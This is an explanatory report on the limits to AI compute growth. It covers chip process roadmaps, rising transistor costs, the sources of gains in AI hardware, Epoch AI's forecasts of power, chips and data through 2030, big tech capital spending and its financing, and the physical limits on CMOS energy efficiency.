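Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025. The name does not give the size of a transistor, and neighbouring transistors are still more than 40 nanometres apart. Jacobs, in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*, reports that N2 fits about 15% more transistors into a given area than the previous process, or up to 20% more in pure logic circuits. Each transistor's gate wraps all the way around the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage.

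The later steps on TSMC's roadmap are no larger. The table combines figures from heise online's *Global market leader* and TSMC (2026), and the date for A16 comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Process | Volume production | Gain in density |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | late 2025 | about 15% over N3E |
| A16 | 2027 | 7–10% over N2P, a variant of N2 |
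| A14 | 2028 | about 20% over N2 |
| A13 | 2029 | about 6% over A14 |

From N2 to A13, density rises by about 28% in three to four years, whereas doubling every two years would have more than tripled it. At the roadmap's pace, density takes about a decade to double. So Windsor's 2017 forecast of a drastic slowdown below 5 nanometres looks about right for density, although "5 nanometres" is a product name, not a physical barrier.

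Transistor counts have held up far better. Nvidia's P100 had about 15 billion transistors in 2016 and the B200 had 208 billion in 2024, a doubling every 2.1 years, almost exactly Moore's rate. But Nvidia kept to that rate partly by using more silicon. The B200 joins two pieces in one package, each close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, is one reason further shrinking costs so much. The size of the smallest detail a machine can print is proportional to λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Current machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33. The Dutch company ASML now sells "high-NA" machines with an NA of 0.55, which can print details 40% smaller. They cost about $400 million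 each, roughly double the price of the current generation, according to TrendForce (2026).

In April 2026 TSMC had no plans to use high-NA machines for any process through 2029. By September it had changed its position somewhat. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reported that TSMC and Samsung intended to adopt the machines within several years, and that they had agreed with Intel on a technical change that could raise the machines' output by 40%. Both reports can be true if TSMC starts after 2029. A machine that prints finer details already exists, and TSMC has held off mostly because of the price.

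The cost of a transistor stopped falling long ago. Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that the decline had ended with the 28-nanometre generation. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Milind Shah of Google supported it at a leading chip conference in 2023, reporting that the cost had been flat since that generation. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes his figures as showing a slight increase since 2012. Each new generation used to cut the cost by about 30%. If that had continued for the seven two-year generations from 2012 to 2026, a transistor would now cost about a twelfth of what it did in 2012.

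Each transistor may now be getting more expensive. PhoneArena's *TSMC officially enters the 2nm chipset realm* relays reports that TSMC charges $30,000 for an N2 wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, against $20,000 for the 3-nanometre generation. TSMC has not confirmed those prices. If a wafer costs 50% more and holds 15–20% more transistors, each transistor costs 25–30% more. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that making a billion transistors for a large AI chip costs about $5.40 on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and will cost about $11 on A16. His model is proprietary and he stresses the direction more than the exact amounts, but every source here points in the same direction. Moore's Law was partly an observation about cost, and that part ended more than ten years ago.

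Buyers accept this because a newer process still saves power and a data centre earns more from each chip than it used to. Bajarin suspects that without AI, the rising costs would have forced a pause or a drastic slowdown at the leading edge. If he is right, AI and chip improvement now depend on each other, and a fall in AI investment would also slow the improvement of chips.

Predictions that chipmaking has reached its limits have a poor record. Mind Matters' *Is Moore's Law Over?* quotes an account of an Intel researcher who warned in 1999 that transistors below 100 nanometres faced physical problems with "no known solutions", which the industry went on to solve. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis also says that past sceptics were wrong, but its report on the main chip conference of 2025 concludes that improvements in density, power and cost have become very slow. Manufacturers' own roadmaps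 now show this slowdown, which is much better evidence than a researcher's worry about the next generation of chips.

### The rising cost of each doubling

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured how much research it took to keep Moore's Law going in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

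The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year with continuous compounding. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers behind this growth by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher's contribution to it fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

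On this account, if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, growth would have been only about 2% a year by 2014. That is a good reason to doubt that exponential progress can continue without increasing research effort. But it does not show that progress is about to stop, since the doubling continued the whole time productivity was falling, although this required research effort to grow by about 7% a year. No economy can keep that up forever, but a booming industry can for quite some time, and AI systems that do research would add to the effort.

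The study also ends in 2014. If TSMC's roadmap is representative, transistor density now grows by about 7% a year even though chipmakers have not cut their research, so that research is probably no longer enough to sustain Moore's Law. Because Bloom and his co-authors measured transistors, their figure is of little use for estimating gains from using the same transistors better.

### What made AI chips better

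In Epoch AI's hardware database, the raw number of operations a chip performs each second rose by about 20% a year, and specialised circuits and numbers with fewer bits added to that. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured growth of 36% a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers. Counting the improvements together, Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown by about 60% a year since 2015.

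The specialised circuits are matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions. A tensor core in Nvidia's V100 of 2017 multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third in a single operation, which combines 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The V100's tensor cores do 16-bit matrix arithmetic about four times as fast as its ordinary circuits. Designers can enlarge and refine matrix units, but they can move most of the arithmetic from general circuits to specialised ones only once.

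Using shorter numbers is also mostly a one-time gain. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and those two or three halvings made chips about four to eight times faster. Only two more halvings are possible between 4 bits and a single bit. Epoch AI thinks developers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025.

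Memory has been harder to improve. Asterisk reports that over twenty years the speed of computer memory rose 30-fold while the speed of arithmetic rose 90,000-fold, so processors increasingly wait for data. The article, written in 2023, calculated that if memory speed were the limit, the compute of the largest models could only triple by 2030. The largest training runs had probably passed that level by 2025. Engineers had placed stacks of fast memory right next to the processor, and programmers had found ways to fetch data less often. One such method, FlashAttention, tripled the training speed of GPT-2. Manufacturers can keep adding layers, but each one makes heat harder to remove, and heat corrupts the stored data.

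TSMC also plans to put far more silicon into each package. It now makes packages of 5.5 reticles, a reticle being the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. For 2028 it plans a 14-reticle package with room for about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory. That is 2.5 times the area in about two years, faster than Moore's Law. TSMC expects to stack A14 chips directly on top of one another in 2029. Packaging can advance for several more generations, but the extra silicon costs money, so performance per package rises much faster than performance per dollar.

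Developers then link these packages together, with more than 100,000 in the largest systems. As they link more packages, the chips spend more time waiting for data from elsewhere in the system, though better networks reduce the wait. According to TSMC, placing the optical connection inside the package doubles its power efficiency and cuts the delay tenfold compared with a plug-in version on the circuit board. Developers can keep adding packages for as long as someone pays for the chips and the electricity.

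Raw speed doesn't measure some of these improvements. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic speed of the installed chips grew only 2.6-fold. Chips can evidently become much more useful without doing more calculations per second.

### Where the growth in training compute came from

The compute of a training run is a product of four things:

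compute = dollars' worth of chips × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it reaches in practice. The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. Dividing the total growth by the growth in FLOP/s per dollar (price-performance) therefore leaves the part due to larger budgets, longer runs and higher utilisation.

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Estimates of growth in chips' price-performance vary more. Epoch AI's hardware database shows 30% a year, and its November 2026 overview gives a doubling about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. Its newer analysis of the chips companies bought found 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with an interval of 36–66%. That average depends heavily on one product launch, because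 price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The newer analysis also adjusts for numerical precision, which the fivefold figure does not, so the two are only roughly comparable.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Growth left to explain | Years to a tenfold gain from chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.8 times | 8.8 |
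| 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 6.8 |
| 1.49 times | 3.4 times | 5.8 |

At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases tenfold in 1.4 years and a hundredfold, roughly the jump between GPT generations up to GPT-4, in just under three. With a fixed budget, cheaper computing alone would take between 11 and 18 years to produce a hundredfold increase. Measured on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply, price-performance accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of the growth.

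Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 using the speed of each chip instead of the speed each dollar buys. It found that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs became 1.53 times as long. By the same logarithmic measure, faster chips contributed about 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer runs 33%. This split attributes more of the growth to hardware because it ignores price. Nvidia's H100 was much faster than the P100 but also cost six times as much, so some of the apparent improvement in technology came from spending more on each chip.

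Longer training runs cannot contribute much more. A developer who trains for too long ends up with a model built on old chips and methods, and a rival who started later can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that the leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that growth stopped and nothing replaced it, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold gain would take 1.8 years. Utilisation has improved by perhaps 10% a year, an estimate based on only 22 models, and it cannot exceed 100%.

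Spending accounts for the rest of the growth. If price-performance improved 1.35-fold a year, run length 1.4-fold and utilisation 1.1-fold, the value of the chips in a single leading run must have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, reached a similar result with a simpler calculation. Compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. Moore's Law accounts for a factor of two, so spending has to grow eightfold over the same period, or nearly triple each year.

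If the price of computing had stopped falling in 2018 and developers had still spent the same amounts, the largest training run of 2026 would have had roughly a tenth of the compute, since improving 1.3 to 1.4 times a year for eight years gives a factor of 8 to 15. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that is a delay of around a year and a half.

This understates the role of hardware, because investors would probably have bought less computing if each dollar had bought a tenth as much, and each calculation would have needed more electricity. It also leaves out everything before 2018. The neural network that set off the current boom in 2012 trained on two video game graphics cards, which were affordable only because of forty years of Moore's Law. AI would not exist in its present form without those decades. But Holloway's version of the argument, in which AI stops improving because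 processors do, is wrong about what has driven AI's progress since.

The computing argument is stronger as a claim about spending. Budgets that more than double every year will run into limits of money and electricity well before transistors reach any physical limit. Once budgets stop growing, growth in compute will depend on better chips. Some of that improvement will have run out by then, because matrix units and shorter numbers have already given most of the gains they can. Buyers could still gain from lower prices, since Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% means they pay around four times what a chip costs to make, but competition can remove that margin only once. If price-performance then rose by 20% a year, the rate at which raw chip speed has grown, a tenfold increase in compute on a fixed budget would take almost 13 years.

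## How long can money, power, chips and data sustain the growth in computing?

The compute available for AI can probably keep growing through the rest of the 2020s, but more slowly than it did up to 2026. Money is the tightest limit, because investment in data centres would reach almost a fifth of US output by 2030 if it kept rising at its recent rate. Shortages of electricity, chips and memory mostly make expansion slower and more expensive. Human-written text on the public web may run short around 2028 or 2029, and nobody yet knows how well substitutes can make up for the shortage.

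### A forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of fourfold growth would give 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

Epoch AI examined four inputs separately. For each one it projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it a single company could devote to one training run, and converted the result into FLOP, on the assumption that a run lasts between two and nine months. Many of these quantities are guesses, so a program drew values at random from a plausible range for each and repeated the calculation many times. The results were these:

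| Input | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | as much computing power as 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay in moving data between chips | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

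Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. It left open whether anyone would pay for the necessary cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The electricity such a run needs can be estimated from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, calculating with shorter numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Meta's, or 6 gigawatts. The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average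 in 2023.

Epoch AI's estimate of how much power one company could put into a training run in 2030 seems too high. It projected 30 gigawatts for AI in the United States and assumed that the leading company would hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single run, which gives 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI has since found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. It also says that power is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A company that had 10% of the 30 gigawatts and used a third of its share for one run would have 1 gigawatt for that run. Companies can move chips from other work to a big run for a few months, and the leading developers are gaining share, so the actual figure is probably between 1 and 8 gigawatts. The United States could still have plenty of electricity for AI in 2030 without any one company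 having enough for an 8-gigawatt run.

### What the spending adds up to

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. Their plans had barely changed by the end of October, at $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

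If spending kept growing by 77% a year, the planned rate for 2026, it would reach $7.1 trillion in 2030. The table compares this with two slower rates. One is 31%, the growth implied by analysts' average forecast of nearly $950 billion for 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The other is 23%, the rate at which the largest cloud companies' cash from operations has been growing. US output was about $31 trillion in 2025 and is assumed to grow by 5% a year, including inflation. The last column shows the growth in spending multiplied by 1.4, a middle estimate of how much more computing each dollar buys every year.

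| Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Share of US output | Yearly growth in new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $7.1 trillion | 18% | 2.5 times |
| 31% | $2.1 trillion | 5% | 1.8 times |
| 23% | $1.7 trillion | 4% | 1.7 times |

Eighteen per cent of output is roughly what the United States now puts into private investment of every kind, including factories, offices and homes. At the same growth rate, the four companies' spending would exceed all US output four years later. These shares are only a rough guide, because some of the money is spent abroad and some has nothing to do with AI, but adjusting for that would not make 77% growth sustainable for long.

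Growth in spending would have to slow within a few years even if the investment paid off very well. The payoff might still be large enough to justify a high level of spending. Epoch AI points out in the 2024 study that the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so a machine that could replace much of that labour would justify an investment of several trillion dollars.

So far, spending has bought about as much computing as the top row of the table suggests. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown twice as fast. Developers have made up the difference by training for longer and by giving the largest runs a bigger share of the available chips. Longer runs will soon stop helping, and the share can't keep growing indefinitely. If training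 compute kept growing twice as fast as the supply, a run that used 5% of the world's AI chips would need 40% of them three years later.

### Who pays

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of what they earned. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash from their operations. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash by about 23%, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter.

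This seems to have happened on schedule. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over this time, so the four companies together were about $27 billion short.

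Investors have filled the gap so far. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds by June, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). But investors are getting nervous. The four largest spenders lost about $900 billion in market value after they reported their third-quarter results, and Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day.

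The income from all this is growing fast, but from a much smaller base. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion for Google's cloud business, up 103% in a year, and $46 billion for Amazon's, up 39%. The two companies' capital spending in the same quarter was about $127 billion, or roughly $1.65 for every dollar of cloud revenue, before any running costs. The comparison is a little harsh, because a data centre earns money for years after its owner has paid for it, and Google says it has more demand than it can serve.

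Some of that cloud revenue also depends on AI developers' finances. Anthropic, which uses data centres belonging to Amazon and other companies, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. If developers' income fell short, the cloud companies would lose customers just as their own bills came due.

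Forecasts of spending in 2027 vary widely, but none shows a fall. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. New spenders include SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres and plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, summarised in its *AI data centers*, concluded in August that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. That may well be right for the next year or so, but the companies now need outside investors' consent to keep growing, and those investors can change their minds within a quarter.

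### Electricity and construction

Data centres have grown about as fast as the 2024 study required. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and by May 2026 the largest, Meta's Prometheus, had the power of 760,000. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and if that trend continues, a single site would have that many in early 2029.

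Planned growth over the next few years is slightly slower than the trend. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growing from 760,000 to that size means doubling about every eight months. Companies may still announce a larger site, but builders also sometimes miss their deadlines.

The record for power at one site has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, because chips have become more efficient. The largest AI supercomputer of 2025 needed around 300 megawatts. At that rate, one site would reach the forecast's 6 gigawatts in early 2029. In a separate study, Epoch AI found that the power needs of AI supercomputers had doubled every year, which would bring the largest to 9 gigawatts in 2030.

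Companies can afford the power stations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that paying for all the gas plants its chips needed would add about 20% to a developer's hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030 because computing per dollar is growing faster than computing per watt. Getting power quickly is harder. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a new transmission line takes about ten, a large transformer can take two years to arrive, and new power plants in the United States had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Many developers would therefore rather build power plants on site or buy power from a plant next door. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a neighboring nuclear station in Pennsylvania, and two utilities objected that it was avoiding its share of the cost of the grid.

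Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. The sites have to exchange updates to the model after every batch of training data. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to circle an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking data centres across the United States, and each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run therefore allows about 240 million updates, enough to train a model with more than a hundred times the compute of the 2030 forecast. Distance is not a major obstacle as long as companies lay enough fibre to carry the data.

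Construction may slow growth in a less obvious way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. The reason is that larger investments require slower kinds of construction:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Time needed |
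|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | build new chip factories | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, and the longer they wait between expansions, the slower computing grows. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its yearly spending was growing about 2.2-fold. Extrapolating this trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits between expansions would delay it to about 2035.

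The evidence of 2026 doesn't yet support this forecast. OpenAI's compute spending has lately grown threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown even faster. Investors have paid for the next expansion before seeing the returns on the last one, and builders have sometimes beaten the usual schedule, as when xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. But delays do occur. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered. The longest waits are for chip factories, and those haven't been tested yet.

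### Chips and memory

Chip production has kept pace with the projections in the 2024 study. Epoch AI expected the number of AI processors to grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of each one by 44%, which together would increase computing power 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. It has actually grown 2.5-fold a year, in the upper half of that range.

The world's stock of AI chips is well on the way to what the forecast requires. If one company can secure a fifth of that stock, a training run that needs 20 million H100-equivalents requires about 100 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock would grow from 15 million to 100 million in about two years. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

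In 2024, the AI chip industry was short of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked kind that AI chips use. Silicon wafers weren't scarce; AI chips needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on its 5-nanometre process. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to add 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026, and they made more of it largely by switching production away from ordinary memory.

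In July the Federal Reserve (2026) described high-bandwidth memory as a constraint that was starting to bind as models grew. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, which includes high-bandwidth memory. The constraint is already raising companies' costs. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion the company planned to spend in 2026, according to Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*. On those figures, about 13% of Microsoft's budget buys no extra equipment. So although a memory shortage doesn't stop anyone from building, it makes spending grow faster than computing.

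Even with enough chips, a training run could become too large for the chips to work together efficiently. A model processes its data in batches and must finish each batch before starting the next. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the output of the layer below it. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so the delays add up, and beyond a certain size a run can't finish in nine months however many chips it uses. Larger batches help until the extra data in each batch teaches the model very little.

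Epoch AI placed this "latency wall" at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or above, more than ten times the size of the run forecast for 2030. Erdil (2024) put it at 2 × 10³¹ but expected problems with moving data to begin at 2 × 10²⁸, a tenth of the forecast size. If he is right, the largest runs of the late 2020s will use their chips less efficiently than current runs do. He thought much larger batches might solve the problem.

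### Text and its substitutes

In 2024 the largest known training datasets contained about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held around 500 trillion after the removal of duplicates. Whether that is a lot depends on how quickly the need for data rises with compute. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the widely used "Chinchilla" scaling law recommends about 20 tokens for each parameter. Combining the two gives

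compute = 0.3 × tokens²

A developer who quadruples compute therefore needs only twice as much data. Going from 15 trillion tokens to 500 trillion takes about five doublings. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer runs out of web text around 2029. At the fivefold rate that Epoch AI has since measured, the text runs out in late 2028. The whole web would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 2030 run would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the web had in 2024.

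Much of the web is also not worth training on. FineWeb, a public dataset, contains only about 15% of the text collected for it. But developers can train on good text more than once. Training on that 15% ten times would give 1.5 times the original number of tokens, although a model presumably learns less from the tenth pass than from the first. Private text might raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens. Because of uncertainties like these, the 2024 study's range for data is the widest of the four, covering more than three orders of magnitude.

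Images and video could add roughly as much training data as text provides, or more. Epoch AI estimated that the internet had about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, with each image or second of video worth perhaps 22 tokens. But it is doubtful how much a model learns about reasoning from video, as Epoch AI acknowledged.

The more promising substitute is synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves. It works where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a model writes many candidate programs, a computer runs them, and the developer keeps only those that pass the tests. The selected programs are better than the model's average output, so training on them can improve the model. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at board games in a similar way, without training on human games.

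Synthetic data takes compute to generate, and Epoch AI estimated how much. A developer might train a model with ten times the compute of an existing one, using text that the existing one writes. To make the text good enough, the old model has to reason step by step, which takes ten times as much compute as answering directly. Producing a token normally takes about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it, and the old model is about three times smaller than the new one. Direct answers would therefore require about a tenth as much compute as the training, and reasoned answers about as much as the training itself. This would double the total compute, which at fivefold growth a year amounts to a one-time delay of about five months.

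This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that generated text is as useful as human writing. Models trained mostly on other models' output can degrade, a problem called model collapse. An unreliable checker also lets errors through, no matter how many candidates it examines. When Epoch AI published the study, nobody had shown that the method worked for the main training of a leading model.

Since then, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has made developers less dependent on text. The model generates its own attempts, so the amount of training material depends on the supply of problems and compute. METR found no serious bottleneck at Anthropic, including in data, but the finding covered only the next 12 months.

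*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, raises the main doubt, which is that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that a model already acquired from text. If a model can solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, training can make it succeed nearly every time, and its scores will rise sharply. But the gains would end once the model reliably did everything it could previously do only by luck. Further progress would require a better base model, and hence more text. The gains since 2024 don't settle this, because improvements in base models and in reinforcement learning would both have raised scores.

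### Which limits come first

Memory and money already limit the growth in computing. Scarce memory raises the price of each unit of compute, but new factories should eventually ease the shortage. Money is the more serious limit. Spending now exceeds the companies' own cash, so it can keep growing by 70% or 80% a year only if investors supply more each year. The average forecast for 2027 already implies less than half that growth rate.

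Developers are likely to reach the useful limit on the length of a training run around 2027. In 2025 Epoch AI thought they could keep increasing the computing used in the largest runs fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work to training. After that, the largest runs can't grow much faster than the total supply of computing, which is growing 2.5-fold a year. That is still rapid, but a tenfold increase would take two and a half years instead of 17 months.

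A shortage of chip factories could limit growth from around 2028. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute. If that kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass $300 billion in early 2028, which is roughly the scale at which Epoch AI expects a developer to need new factories. A factory started at the end of 2026 would open in 2030 or 2031. Chipmakers are already building some new factories, and AI companies can outbid phone makers for existing capacity, but several developers growing at this rate would soon need more chips than chipmakers have planned to make.

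Web text would run short at about the same time, in 2028 or 2029. Electricity at a single site might also run short then, since a 6-gigawatt campus would be needed by early 2029. Power plants that take three to five years to plan and build have to be under way by about now to help. If they are late, developers can spread their runs over more sites or train more slowly. The shortage of text is harder to assess because its effect depends on how good the substitutes are. Delays in moving data would be the last of these limits to matter, probably around 2030, unless Erdil's lower threshold is right.

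The forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 is still technically feasible, but it requires investors to be about as willing to fund it over the next three years as they were in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up, also judged that the trends could continue. It listed a change in investors' mood, tighter regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons they might not.

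*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the scale-up of the six or so years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. Measured on a logarithmic scale, this slowdown would reduce growth from 5 times a year to between 1.5 and 1.7 times. The table of spending gives a similar rate if investment grows only as fast as the companies' cash. The slowdown would be severe, but at 1.6 times a year compute would still increase a hundredfold in about ten years.

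A real stop would require something worse than a limit on growth, such as a crash in which investors withdrew. If spending fell by half and stayed there, companies would at first buy half as much new computing each year. But if each dollar kept buying 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, purchases would return to their old level after about two years, and the chips already in data centres would keep running in the meantime. The recovery might take longer, because a crash would also slow the improvement of chips.

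## How far are today's computers from the limits set by physics?

The chips that run AI could probably become about a hundred times more energy-efficient before conventional silicon reaches its limit, which would take until around 2040 at recent rates of improvement. The laws of physics allow far greater efficiency. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that human-level intelligence is possible with very little power, but not how to build a machine that achieves it.

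A chip's energy efficiency determines how much computing a developer gets from a given supply of electricity. With chips a hundred times more efficient, a 6-gigawatt campus could do work that would take 600 gigawatts today, more than the United States generates on average.

### The limit of conventional silicon

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations a conventional processor could ever perform with one joule of energy, which is one watt for one second. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips.) They assumed 4-bit numbers, about the shortest that are useful for AI, and added up two costs, the energy to switch transistors and the energy to charge the wires between them:

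energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

They then estimated how good each of these quantities could get:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | earlier studies of the minimum for a conventional switch |
| N, transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300, of which a tenth switch at once; control circuits add more |
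| c, capacitance of the wires | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | today's value at worst, a tenth of it at best |
| L, wire per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | five times the spacing of future transistors |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 today |

At the midpoint of each range (on a logarithmic scale), transistors and wires use about the same energy, roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each, so shrinking the transistors isn't enough. The wires' capacitance per metre has barely changed in over a decade, and the voltage can only fall so far in practice. In theory a transistor still works at 36 millivolts, but it then passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saved.

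A program drew random values from these ranges many times. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction. Nvidia's H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, but on 16-bit numbers, which take about 16 times more circuitry to multiply than the numbers in the estimate. After adjusting for this, Ho and colleagues put the limit at 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation.

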